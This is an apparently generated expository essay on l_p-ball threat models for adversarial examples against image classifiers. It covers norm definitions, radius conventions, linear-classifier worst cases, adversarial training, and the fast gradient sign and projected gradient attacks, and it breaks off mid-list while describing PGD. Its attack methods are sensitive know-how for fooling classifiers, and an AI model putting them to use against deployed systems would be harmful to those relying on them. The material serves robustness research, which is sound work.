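# The l_p ball of permitted image changes: what a small change means for each value of p

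## Images as points, and the set of permitted changes

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Classifiers built from neural networks label ordinary photographs very accurately, but someone who can inspect the network can often change the label by altering the photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing the effect.

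Anyone can change a classifier's answer by replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a truck, so research on attacks needs a rule for which changes are allowed. This rule is part of the threat model, which in security research describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In work on images, the term often means only the capability, that is, the set of altered images the attacker may submit. The usual rule allows every image within a fixed distance of the original, usually measured with an l_p norm, and the resulting set is an l_p ball. Researchers choose p, most often 1, 2 or infinity, and these values limit the total change, the straight-line distance from the original and the change to each pixel, respectively.

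### Coordinates, perturbations and sizes

A greyscale image that is h pixels high and w pixels wide is a list of h × w brightness values. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. A list of n numbers gives the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space, so two images can be near each other or far apart. Carlini and Wagner scale every coordinate to lie between 0 and 1. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, are 32 pixels square and have 3,072 coordinates. The larger photographs of ImageNet, at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, have 150,528.

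Subtract the original image from the changed one, coordinate by coordinate, and the result is the perturbation, written δ (delta). For p of 1 or more, its l_p size is

||δ||_p = (|δ_1|^p + |δ_2|^p + … + |δ_n|^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1 the formula adds up the absolute changes. At p = 2 it gives ordinary Euclidean distance. As p grows, the size depends more and more on M, the largest absolute change of any coordinate. The sum has n terms, at least one equal to M^p and none larger, so the size lies between M and n^(1/p) × M. With 3,072 coordinates, the factor n^(1/p) is 55.4 at p = 2, 2.23 at p = 10 and 1.08 at p = 100, and it tends to 1 as p grows. The size therefore tends to M, which is called the l_infinity norm, or maximum norm, of the change.

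The l_0 count, at the other end of the range, is the number of coordinates that changed. Dropping the outer root from the l_p norm and letting p shrink to 0 gives this count, because every nonzero |δ_i|^p then tends to 1. It is not a norm, though people habitually call it one, because doubling a perturbation would have to double its norm but leaves the count unchanged. The unit counted can also vary, and Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so a pixel with all three colours altered counts once.

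### The permitted set

A classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. *Square Attack* (2019) has a compact definition of an adversarial example x' for an image x whose true class is y, and it consists of three conditions:

- the highest score at x' belongs to some class other than y;
- ||x' − x||_p ≤ ε;
- every coordinate of x' lies between 0 and 1.

The last two conditions together define the permitted set, which is the part of the l_p ball of radius ε (epsilon) around x that lies within the valid pixel range. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. Usually the classifier must also have labeled the original image correctly, although some papers count any change of answer, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. This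 definition assumes that a small enough change leaves the true class the same, and whether people agree is an empirical question.

The valid pixel range has little effect on the l_infinity ball but cuts away much more of the l_1 ball. Under the maximum norm, each coordinate may move by up to ε in either direction, and the range trims that interval only where it passes 0 or 1. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, give the customary CIFAR-10 radii as 12 for l_1, 0.5 for l_2 and 8/255 for l_infinity. At each corner of an l_1 ball of radius 12, a single coordinate has moved by 12, but no coordinate can move by more than 1, so every corner lies outside the space of images. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) likewise states that adding a cap of 1 on the change of each coordinate leaves the conventional l_1 set unchanged.

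Ignoring the valid range when projecting onto the ball can weaken an attack. Two earlier l_1 attacks moved each proposed image to the nearest point of the ball and then clipped it to the valid range. For example, suppose an image has two coordinates, 0.9 and 0.5, the radius is 0.4, and an attack proposes raising the coordinates by 0.4 and 0.2. The nearest point of the ball raises them by 0.3 and 0.1. Clipping then limits the first coordinate to 1.0, so the total change is 0.2, half of what the radius allows. The nearest point of the actual permitted set raises them by 0.1 and 0.2, a total of 0.3. Croce and Hein prove that the shortcut never lands farther from the original than the exact method and often lands strictly nearer, so the attack misses part of the permitted set.

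### Fixing the radius, or finding the smallest one

Researchers use the ball both to evaluate classifiers and to train them. In a fixed-radius evaluation, they choose ε, attack every test image inside its permitted set, and report the robust accuracy, which is the share of images the classifier still gets right. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) train a classifier by finding the permitted perturbation that maximises the loss (a number that grows as the classifier's scores move away from the right label), then adjusting the classifier to reduce that maximum loss.

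In a smallest-radius evaluation, the attack looks for the smallest perturbation of each image that causes a mistake, and the researcher reports the mean or median size. *AttackBench* (2024) defines a fixed-radius attack as optimising the loss with size as the constraint, and a minimum-norm attack as optimising the size with misclassification as the constraint. The minimum-norm attack is harder to run because misclassification is either true or false, so it has no slope for an optimiser to follow. Szegedy and colleagues got around this by minimising a weighted sum of the squared l_2 size and the loss for the desired wrong label, and searching for the weight that gave the closest adversarial example.

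Robust accuracy and the smallest adversarial distances give the same information if one keeps all the distances and computes the accuracy at every radius ε. Suppose five images have smallest adversarial l_2 perturbations of 0 (the classifier was already wrong), 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1. At radius 0.5 the robust accuracy is 40%, because two of the five distances exceed 0.5. At radius 0.3 it is 60%, and at radius 1 it is 20%. As ε increases, the robust accuracy falls below one half at the median distance, 0.4.

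In practice, we know only the distances that attacks have found, which may be larger than the true smallest distances. An attack that finds an adversarial example at distance 0.4 proves that the smallest distance is at most 0.4, but a better attack might find one at 0.1. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that attacks of the time sometimes drastically overestimated the smallest distance. Robust accuracy measured by attack can also be too high, but not too low. A lower bound on the smallest distance requires a certificate, which is a proof that no permitted change within some radius alters the answer.

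Papers commonly report only one point of the curve. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) examined 22 papers from three machine-learning conferences and found that 12 reported results for only one radius. A ranking at one radius may not hold at another, because the curves can cross. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured 20 defended classifiers on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, and found that changing the radius moved 17 of the CIFAR-10 classifiers by at least five places in the l_2 ranking. Under l_infinity they saw only one pair of curves cross beyond the standard radius, so a ranking at that radius still has some value.

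### Three perturbations measured four ways

All of this assumes that p has already been chosen. We can see what p does by changing a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, in three ways.

| Perturbation | l_0 count | l_1 | l_2 | l_infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: every coordinate moves by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| B: one coordinate moves by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C: 300 coordinates move by 0.1 | 300 | 30 | 1.73 | 0.1 |

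(B is possible only if the coordinate starts at 0 or at 1. A and C are always possible, as every coordinate has room to move that far in at least one direction.)

Which of the three changes is largest depends on p. Measured by l_1, A is the largest and B the smallest. Measured by l_infinity, the order is reversed, with B ten times the size of C and about 32 times the size of A. The l_2 sizes of A and C are almost equal. As p increases, C overtakes A at about 2.01, B overtakes A at about 2.32, and B overtakes C at about 2.48.

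A, B and C also differ in which balls contain them at the customary radii of 12 for l_1, 0.5 for l_2 and 8/255 for l_infinity. A lies on the edge of the l_infinity ball and far outside the other two. B is well inside the l_1 ball and outside the others. C is outside all three.

A single formula produces every entry in the three norm columns. If k coordinates each move by the same amount a, the sum in the definition is k × a^p, and the size is

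a × k^(1/p)

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) uses this expression in its tests of human perception. It describes the trade-off between how many coordinates change and how much each one changes. Suppose an attacker has used the whole radius to change k coordinates by the same amount and wants to change 4k instead. Each change must shrink to a quarter of its size at p = 1 and to half at p = 2. At p = infinity the changes need not shrink, because the radius doesn't limit how many coordinates change. The l_0 count also involves no trade-off, because it limits only the number of coordinates changed, and each can change by any amount within the valid range.

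### Diamond, circle, square

If an image has only two coordinates, the balls can be drawn in a plane, with the original image at the centre, the change in one coordinate on the horizontal axis and the change in the other on the vertical axis. At radius 1, the l_1 ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes, the l_2 ball is a circle, and the l_infinity ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes. Their boundaries all meet at the four points where one coordinate changes by 1 and the other doesn't change. Along the diagonals, where both coordinates change by the same amount, the diamond extends to a change of 0.5 in each coordinate, the circle to 0.71 and the square to 1. The most harmful change in each shape depends on the classifier, though for a linear classifier the worst point of the diamond or the square is always a corner. The images that differ from the original in at most one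 coordinate form a cross along the two axes, and the valid range of coordinate values limits its length.

In two dimensions, the diamond, disc and square of radius 1 look similar, with areas of 2, 3.14 and 4. They quickly become less alike as the number of dimensions grows, because in n dimensions the diamond fills only 1/n! of the cube of the same radius. That fraction is one sixth in three dimensions and less than one part in three million in ten.

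### How far one norm bounds another

The exact relation between the sizes is a pair of inequalities. For any perturbation of n coordinates, and any p ≤ q,

||δ||_q ≤ ||δ||_p ≤ n^(1/p − 1/q) × ||δ||_q

To prove the left half of the inequality, we rescale a nonzero perturbation δ so that its l_p size is 1. Every coordinate is then at most 1 in absolute value. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power never makes it bigger, so |δ_i|^q ≤ |δ_i|^p for every i. The sum of the q-th powers is therefore at most the sum of the p-th powers, which is 1, so the l_q size is also at most 1. Undoing the rescaling multiplies both sizes by the same factor, so the inequality holds for the original perturbation too. The two sizes are equal when only one coordinate changes, as in row B.

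For the right half, use the fact that the function t^(q/p) curves upwards when q is at least p. Averaging some numbers and then applying such a function gives at most what one gets by applying the function first and averaging afterwards. Apply this to the numbers |δ_i|^p:

((1/n) × sum of |δ_i|^p)^(q/p) ≤ (1/n) × sum of |δ_i|^q

Taking the q-th root of both sides gives n^(−1/p) × ||δ||_p ≤ n^(−1/q) × ||δ||_q, and moving the powers of n to one side finishes the proof. When q is infinite, the result follows more quickly from the fact that each of the n terms is at most M^p. Equality holds when every coordinate moves by the same amount, as in row A.

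The factor n^(1/p − 1/q) is large for images, so a radius that is small in one norm can allow large changes in another. Between l_1 and l_2, or between l_2 and l_infinity, the factor is the square root of n, which is 55.4 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet image of 150,528 coordinates. Between l_1 and l_infinity it is n. For example, an l_infinity radius of 4/255 on ImageNet, a standard choice according to Scionis and colleagues, allows perturbations with an l_2 size of up to 6.1 and an l_1 size of up to 2,361. The standard radii for those two norms are 3 and 40.

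Guarantees shrink by the same factors. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) converts a certificate for l_1 radius 4 on CIFAR-10 into an l_2 radius of 4/55.4, or about 0.072. This is roughly half of the paper's smallest target l_2 radius, 36/255 (0.141). For an ImageNet image, the same l_1 certificate would imply an l_2 radius of only 0.01.

A classifier that withstands every change in both an l_1 ball and an l_infinity ball can still fail on a change with a small l_2 size. Suppose the l_1 ball has radius 12 and the l_infinity ball has radius 8/255. Raising one coordinate by 0.1 and the other 3,071 by 0.005 each gives a change with l_1 size 15.5 and l_infinity size 0.1, which lies outside both balls. Its l_2 size is only 0.29, well inside the customary l_2 ball. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models* (2021) puts the largest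 l_2 radius covered by the two guarantees at about 0.22. If the classifier is linear, the radius rises to about 0.62, because a flat boundary that misses both balls also misses every straight line between them. For networks that are linear only in pieces, the paper says only that the larger figure is plausible. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) treats the general case and finds that the guarantee from the two balls alone weakens as the number of coordinates grows, while the guarantee that also covers the straight lines between them does not depend on that number.

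### Why a bare epsilon means nothing

The same bound, ε = 0.5, permits very different changes under different norms. Under l_1, the attacker may move one coordinate by half its range or spread the same total change over several coordinates. Under l_2, 0.5 is the usual radius for CIFAR-10, and it allows the attacker to move every coordinate by 0.009. Under l_infinity, as Carlini and colleagues observe, the attacker can turn any image into a solid grey rectangle, so no classifier can beat random guessing.

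I don't think there is a neutral way to convert a radius from one norm to another. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) scales the radius in proportion to n^(1/p), which keeps the average change per coordinate constant. Applied to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, that rule gives the sizes in row A, 96.4 for l_1 and 1.74 for l_2, both far above the customary radii. Matching the norms on single-coordinate changes instead would give them all the same ε, which is the grey-rectangle problem again. Each rule equalises the norms for only one kind of perturbation, so the customary radii are separate conventions for each norm.

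Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, chose radii by experiment instead. For each norm, they looked for a smallest radius at which a classifier trained against the attack is about as accurate as one trained on unaltered images, and a largest radius at which the attack either cuts accuracy substantially or confuses people. On ImageNet photographs, the ranges were 1 to 32 for l_infinity, 150 to 4,800 for l_2 and 9,562.5 to 612,000 for l_1. When they deliberately used mismatched ranges, the l_1 attack looked stronger than it did in the full results.

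Those radii look enormous because Kang and colleagues measured pixels on the 0-to-255 scale that ordinary image files use. Dividing by 255 converts them to a 0-to-1 scale and gives 0.004 to 0.125, 0.59 to 18.8, and 37.5 to 2,400. The same division works for every p from 1 to infinity, since multiplying all the changes by a constant multiplies the size by that constant. The l_0 count is the same on any scale. To avoid confusion between scales, Carlini and Wagner state that switching one greyscale pixel from fully on to fully off is a change of 1, not 255. Foolbox, a software library of attacks, has avoided the ambiguity by scaling its steps to the pixel range, so that an epsilon of 0.1 means 10% of the range on either scale.

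Mistakes of scale are easier to make with normalised inputs. Many networks expect each colour channel to have its mean subtracted and the result divided by its standard deviation. For the red channel of ImageNet, these are usually 0.485 and 0.229, so a raw radius of 8/255 becomes 0.137 and the valid range becomes −2.12 to 2.25. Someone who applies 8/255 directly to the normalised values permits a raw change of only 0.007, less than two of the 255 brightness steps, and will report a classifier as far more robust than it is. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) defines the radius on the raw scale, then converts both it and the clipping limits to the normalised scale. Because the standard deviations differ between channels, each channel needs its own conversion, and an l_2 ball on the raw scale becomes slightly stretched on the normalised one.

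Some papers also divide the norm by the number of coordinates. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) limits the mean absolute change to 4/255 and separately caps the change to each coordinate. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so a mean of 4/255 corresponds to an l_1 norm of 48.2, about four times the usual radius of 12.

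## A linear classifier attacked under each norm

For a linear classifier, short formulas give the most harmful change in every l_p ball, so the effect of p is easy to see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attacked a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when every pixel could change by up to 0.25. They considered this large radius reasonable because nearly every MNIST pixel is close to fully on or fully off, and people can still read the altered digits.

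The classifier is a logistic regression. It has a weight w_i for each of the 784 pixels and a constant b, and it computes the score

w·x + b = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_784 x_784 + b

A positive score means one digit and a negative score means the other. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, the sum of the products w_i δ_i, whatever the image. An attacker who wants to raise the score looks for the largest w·δ in the ball. Reversing the sign of every change lowers the score by the same amount. (The formulas here ignore the valid pixel range, which can force an l_1 attacker to use more than one pixel.)

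### The worst change for each p

Under l_infinity, the limit ε applies to each coordinate separately, so the attacker can choose each change independently. To raise the score the most, the attacker moves every coordinate by the full ε, up if its weight is positive and down if negative. Each coordinate then adds ε|w_i| to the score, for a total gain of ε||w||_1.

Under l_1, the absolute changes to all coordinates can sum to at most ε. Changing coordinate i by one unit can raise the score by |w_i|, however much that coordinate has already changed. The best attack therefore puts the entire change into the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, which raises the score by ε||w||_∞. If several weights tie for largest in absolute value, any split among their coordinates works equally well.

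For values of p between these two, the budget is a limit of ε^p on the sum of |δ_i|^p, and each further unit of change on a coordinate uses more of it than the last. Write t_i for the absolute change of coordinate i. Increasing t_i slightly raises the score at the rate |w_i| and uses the budget at the rate p t_i^(p−1). At the best perturbation, the ratio of these two rates is the same for every coordinate with a nonzero weight, because otherwise the attacker could gain by moving some of the budget to a coordinate with a higher ratio. So t_i is proportional to |w_i|^(1/(p−1)). If q is the number for which 1/p + 1/q = 1, then 1/(p−1) equals q − 1, and scaling the perturbation to l_p size ε gives

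δ_i = ε × sign(w_i) × |w_i|^(q−1) / ||w||_q^(q−1)

Multiplying each δ_i by w_i and adding up gives a gain of ε||w||_q.

A single formula thus covers every p from 1 to infinity: the largest possible rise in the score is

ε × ||w||_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The l_q norm is the dual of the l_p norm. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) defines the dual norm as this maximum at radius 1. The l_1 and l_infinity norms are dual to each other, and the l_2 norm is its own dual.

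The exponent q − 1 determines the shape of the worst perturbation. At p = 2 the exponent equals 1, so the changes are proportional to the weights. As p grows, the exponent falls towards 0 and the changes approach equal size. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and the perturbation concentrates on the pixel with the largest weight in absolute value.

The formula also gives the exact smallest adversarial distance, without any attack or certificate. An image with score s lies at l_p distance |s| / ||w||_q from the boundary between the two classes.

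### Four weights

For example, a classifier with four coordinates might have weights w = (3, −2, 1, 0.5). Their absolute values sum to 6.5, the square root of the sum of their squares is 3.77, and the largest absolute value is 3.

| p | Gain per unit of radius | Radius for a gain of 1 | Changes that achieve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinity | 6.5 | 0.154 | 0.154, −0.154, 0.154, 0.154 |
| 3 | 4.45 | 0.225 | 0.185, −0.151, 0.107, 0.075 |
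| 2 | 3.77 | 0.265 | 0.211, −0.140, 0.070, 0.035 |
| 1.5 | 3.31 | 0.303 | 0.249, −0.111, 0.028, 0.007 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.333, 0, 0, 0 |

A perturbation designed for one norm can be far from optimal under another. Moving all four coordinates equally, which is best under l_infinity, gains 3.25 per unit of radius under l_2, where the maximum is 3.77. Under l_1 it gains only 1.63, where the maximum is 3.

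This waste is visible in the attack on 3s and 7s. The pixels near the edge of the image have weights close to zero, but the l_infinity attack still moves them by the full 0.25 because this doesn't increase the l_infinity norm of the change. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, repeated the experiment on a more robust logistic regression. They also tried an attack that changed each pixel in proportion to its weight, up to a limit of ±0.25, so that pixels with tiny weights moved less. The error rate barely changed, from 59.1% to 58.9%, while the mean l_2 distortion fell from 4.57% to 4.00%.

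### Larger images

Suppose a classifier has n weights, all of absolute size m. The worst gain is then

- ε·m·n under l_infinity;
- ε·m·√n under l_2;
- ε·m under l_1.

An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 image. If ε and m stay the same, moving from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet multiplies the worst gain by 49 under l_infinity and by 7 under l_2, and leaves it unchanged under l_1. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on the l_infinity case, in which many tiny changes add up to a large one. If every coordinate instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change in the score is only ε·m·√n. For an image of 784 pixels, the worst change under l_infinity is 28 times that.

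One way to choose a radius for larger images is to keep the worst gain constant. The radius must then shrink in proportion to 1/n under l_infinity and 1/√n under l_2, and stay the same under l_1. The other way is to use the n^(1/p) rule, which keeps the average change per coordinate constant and makes the worst gain proportional to m·n under every norm. Both calculations depend on how m changes with image size, and there is no reason to expect m to stay the same.

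Even if m does stay the same, the score w·x grows with n too, so the attack has the same effect relative to the score as before, as Tanay and Griffin (2016) point out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels per side, trained a linear classifier at each size, and found the l_2 radius at which 99% of test digits were misclassified. This radius was 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing by √n gives a root-mean-square change per pixel of 0.164 and 0.155, so the change per pixel was nearly the same even though the large images had 51 times as many pixels.

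Enlarging images need not make them easier to attack. If each pixel is replaced with a b by b block of copies, a new classifier can average each block and then apply the old classifier. Averaging divides the l_2 size of any perturbation by at least b, so if the old classifier was robust at radius ε, the new one is robust at radius bε. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) uses this relation to argue that high dimension alone does not make adversarial examples unavoidable.

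However, training may not find the classifier that averages. Engineers usually start neural networks with random weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, which keeps signals at a similar strength from layer to layer. With m proportional to 1/√n, the gain for a constant change per coordinate grows as √n. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* proves that many common networks have this growth before training. It also found the same trend after training on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to as much as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. Strong adversarial training weakened the trend and eventually removed it.

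Real high-resolution photographs contain detail that enlarged ones lack. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same images to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels per side, and trained separate networks at each size. They measured the mean squared change per coordinate enough to fool the most robust network on 90% of images. From the smallest size to the largest, this value fell by a factor of about 6 for food photographs and by a factor of more than 20 when the task was to identify which AI image generator had made a picture.

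These figures look different when converted to l_2 radii. The radius rose from about 2.0 to 5.2 on the food photographs and from about 0.93 to 1.2 on the generated pictures, while √n rose by a factor of 6.25. Larger images would therefore seem safer at a fixed l_2 radius, but more vulnerable if the radius were scaled with √n. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from the geometry of images or from the design of the networks.

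### Training against the l_infinity ball

The dual norm also shows what adversarial training does to a linear classifier. Label one digit y = +1 and the other y = −1. The margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right, and ordinary training minimises the average over the training images of

ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = log(1 + e^z)

The function ζ is nearly 0 when z is very negative and nearly z when z is large. To lower the margin as much as possible, the attacker moves each coordinate by ε in the direction opposite to the sign of y w_i. This subtracts ε||w||_1 from the margin for either digit. As ζ always increases, the largest loss in the ball is

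ζ(ε||w||_1 − y(w·x + b))

For another l_p ball, ||w||_q replaces ||w||_1. The formula printed by Goodfellow and colleagues also multiplies ε||w||_1 by y, which is correct for y = +1, but for y = −1 it would make the loss smaller when ||w||_1 is larger.

Ordinary weight decay also discourages large weights, but it adds its penalty, such as λ||w||_1, outside ζ. That penalty therefore doesn't depend on the margin, while the adversarial penalty nearly vanishes for images that the classifier gets right by a wide margin. Suppose ε||w||_1 is 2. The attack then raises the loss by only 0.0003 for an image with a margin of 10, by 1 for a margin of 1, and by 1.99 for a margin of −5. Weight decay with λ = ε adds 2 in all three cases.

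Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that weight decay overestimates what an attacker can do, especially when there are many classes, because a single perturbation usually can't line up with every class's weights at once. On one kind of neural network, they got good results from adversarial training at ε = 0.25, but weight decay on the first layer was too strong even at a coefficient of 0.0025, and left the network with more than 5% error on its training images.

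Whether the penalty vanishes depends on the loss. If a linear model predicts a number and training minimises the squared error, the worst loss in the l_infinity ball is (|error| + ε||w||_1)². A penalty of ε²||w||_1² therefore remains even when the error is zero. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) notes that this closely resembles the lasso, a standard method that adds a multiple of ||w||_1 to the squared error.

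Weight decay can still make the 3-versus-7 classifier much more robust. Galloway and colleagues set the initial weights to the average 3 minus the average 7 and trained with a penalty on the l_2 norm of the weights. Their classifier had an error of 59% under attack at radius 0.25, compared with 99% for the original classifier, and an error of 4% on unaltered digits, compared with 1.6%. A penalty on the l_1 norm, with random starting weights, reduced the error under attack to 43%, with about the same error on unaltered digits.

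Weight decay can produce this improvement only by changing the direction of w or the position of the boundary. Halving w and b halves both the score and the dual norm, so smaller weights alone leave every distance to the boundary unchanged. Galloway and colleagues reduced the error under attack to 25% with a much stronger l_1 penalty, but they warn that a single figure like this is weak evidence about other attacks and radii.

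### Are deep networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason as the logistic regression. Most networks are built from linear or nearly linear parts, because these are easier to train. If the loss is close to linear around an image, the gradient of the loss (its slope along each coordinate) takes the place of w. An attack of radius ε then raises the loss by about ε times the dual norm of the gradient.

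One reason to believe this is that a single step along the signs of the gradient fools many deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues also compared two simple classifiers of all ten digits at radius 0.25. A linear one misclassified 99.9% of attacked digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A radial basis function network, whose scores fall off with distance from stored templates, misclassified 55.4%, with only 1.2% confidence on its mistakes. They also tested both classifiers on images made to fool a deep network. When the linear classifier and the deep network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the radial basis function network and the deep network.

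*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability* supports a version of this view for very small changes. Its experiments used CIFAR-10 networks trained in several ways and attacked at an l_infinity radius of 0.5% of the pixel range. The share of images whose predicted class the attack could change depended almost entirely on the average size of the gradient, regardless of the training method.

Tanay and Griffin object that linearity is not enough to produce adversarial examples, even in many dimensions. They trained a linear classifier on images of 100 by 100 pixels whose left half was random noise and whose right half was either black or white. It learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. If the weights on the left are exactly zero, no l_infinity change smaller than 0.5 can alter the answer, and a change of 0.5 that does so turns the right half grey, so a person couldn't classify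 the image either. This refutes the claim that linear behaviour in many dimensions always produces adversarial examples, but not the weaker claim, which Goodfellow and colleagues also make, that a linear classifier can have them.

They also doubt that the 3-versus-7 attack resembles attacks on deep networks. The changes to the digits are plainly visible and look roughly like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, whereas changes that fool a network on photographs can be invisible and look like noise. They propose instead that the boundary can tilt until it lies close to the data, which linearity permits but doesn't cause. If a classifier puts weight on a combination of pixels that hardly varies among ordinary images, its outputs on those images barely change, but ||w||_q grows and the distance to the boundary shrinks.

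*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives more direct evidence against the linear explanation. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of image space and change slope at the borders between them. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed every border along the straight line from an image to its attacked version. The line crossed many regions, typically more than a line of the same length in a random direction. These crossings matter because the gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

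Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that adversarially trained networks crossed up to five times fewer borders for the same change. The robust networks were thus more linear, the opposite of what one would expect if excessive linearity caused the vulnerability.

I think these results are compatible with the success of gradient attacks. The gradient can give an attack a direction in which the loss rises, even when it badly predicts how far the loss will rise. The average size of the gradient can likewise rank networks by vulnerability, even if the predictions for individual images are inaccurate. But for a deep network, ε times the dual norm of the gradient only estimates the largest rise in loss within the ball, and the true value may be larger or smaller. Stronger attacks therefore take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

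## The maximum norm: every pixel may change, each by a little

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into the ImageNet classes, labelled the original a panda with 60% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues then moved each coordinate up or down by 0.007. The result looks the same to a person, but the network labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence.

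On GoogLeNet's scale for pixel values, 0.007 is about one step of an ordinary 8-bit image, which has 256 brightness levels per coordinate. Goodfellow adds in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, a post for general readers, that the attack changed the 32-bit numbers entering the network too little to alter the published 8-bit picture. These descriptions don't quite agree, because a change of one step would show up in an 8-bit file. Either way, the change is at the limit of what such a file can record.

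### One interval for each coordinate

Requiring the largest change of any coordinate to be at most ε amounts to n separate requirements, one for each coordinate:

|δ_i| ≤ ε for every i

Each coordinate may move within its own interval, regardless of how far the others move. At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, a coordinate with the value 120 (on the 0-to-255 scale of image files) may take any value from 112 to 128. A coordinate at 3 may take any value from 0 to 11, because values below 0 are not valid. All 3,072 coordinates of the image may move to the ends of their intervals at once, but raising a single coordinate from 120 to 129 puts the image outside the ball, even if the other 3,071 are unchanged.

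A coordinate far from 0 and 255 has 17 permitted whole-number values. If this is true of all 3,072 coordinates, the ball contains 17^3072 different 8-bit images, a number with about 3,780 digits. An attacker can't check them one by one, so they have to search.

### Clipping

A search will often propose an image outside the ball and must then bring it back. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, do this with one formula per coordinate. If x_i is the original value, v_i is the proposed value and ε is a number of brightness levels, the restored value is

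min{255, x_i + ε, max{0, x_i − ε, v_i}}

The inner part raises a value that is too low, and the outer part lowers one that is too high. If ε = 8 and the original value is 120, a proposed value of 131 becomes 128, 105 becomes 112, and 125 stays the same. If the original value is 250, a proposed value of 260 becomes 255.

Clipping also yields the permitted image nearest to the proposal in Euclidean distance. The squared distance is a sum with one term per coordinate, and the attacker can minimise each term without affecting the rest. This still works with the valid range included, because the overlap of two intervals is another interval. The attacker can clip to the ball and to the valid range in either order and get the same image. With the l_1 ball, projecting onto the ball and then clipping to the valid range can leave part of the radius unused.

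### One step along the signs

The attack on the panda is the fast gradient sign method. Backpropagation, the calculation that also drives training, gives the slope of the loss J along every coordinate in a single pass. The attacker discards the size of each slope, keeps its sign, and moves the coordinate by the full ε in that direction:

x' = x + ε × sign(∇_x J)

This is exactly the worst change in the ball for a linear classifier, as derived in the previous section, but for a deep network it is a guess based on the slopes at the original image.

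The guess is often good enough to fool a network. On MNIST digits at radius 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a maxout network (a deep network built from linear pieces) on 89.4% of the images, and the network's average confidence was 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a step of 0.1 gave an error rate of 87.15%. Preprocessing had left those pixel values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this step isn't comparable with a radius of 0.1 on raw pixel values.

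Almost any other point of the ball does less damage. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network partly on images from the sign method, its error under the attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they instead added +ε or −ε to each pixel at random, the error was still 86.2%. Random changes mostly cancel out, as they do for a linear classifier, so few of the training images were difficult.

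### Many small steps

Kurakin and colleagues repeat the step and recompute the slopes each time. Every repetition moves each coordinate by one brightness level and then clips the result. They set the number of repetitions to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. At radius ε = 8 this gives ten repetitions, two more than it takes to reach the edge of the ball.

They compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the Inception v3 network. The single step halved the network's accuracy at a radius of only 2 levels, but larger radii reduced it little further until about 32. Accuracy approached zero only near 128 levels, where people can't recognise the pictures either. The repeated method worked better at radii below about 48, and it left the content of the image intact. The difference is also large on MNIST, where Xu, Evans and Qi (*Feature Squeezing*, 2017) attacked 100 digits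 at a radius of about 0.3. One step fooled an ordinary network on 46% of the digits, and repeated steps fooled it on 91%.

Mądry and colleagues used a version with a random start, which they call projected gradient descent, or PGD. ("Projection" means the return to the nearest permitted point, and since the attack raises the loss, it descends on the negative of the loss.) The attack begins at a random point in the ball and repeats three operations:

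- compute the slopes of the loss at the current image;
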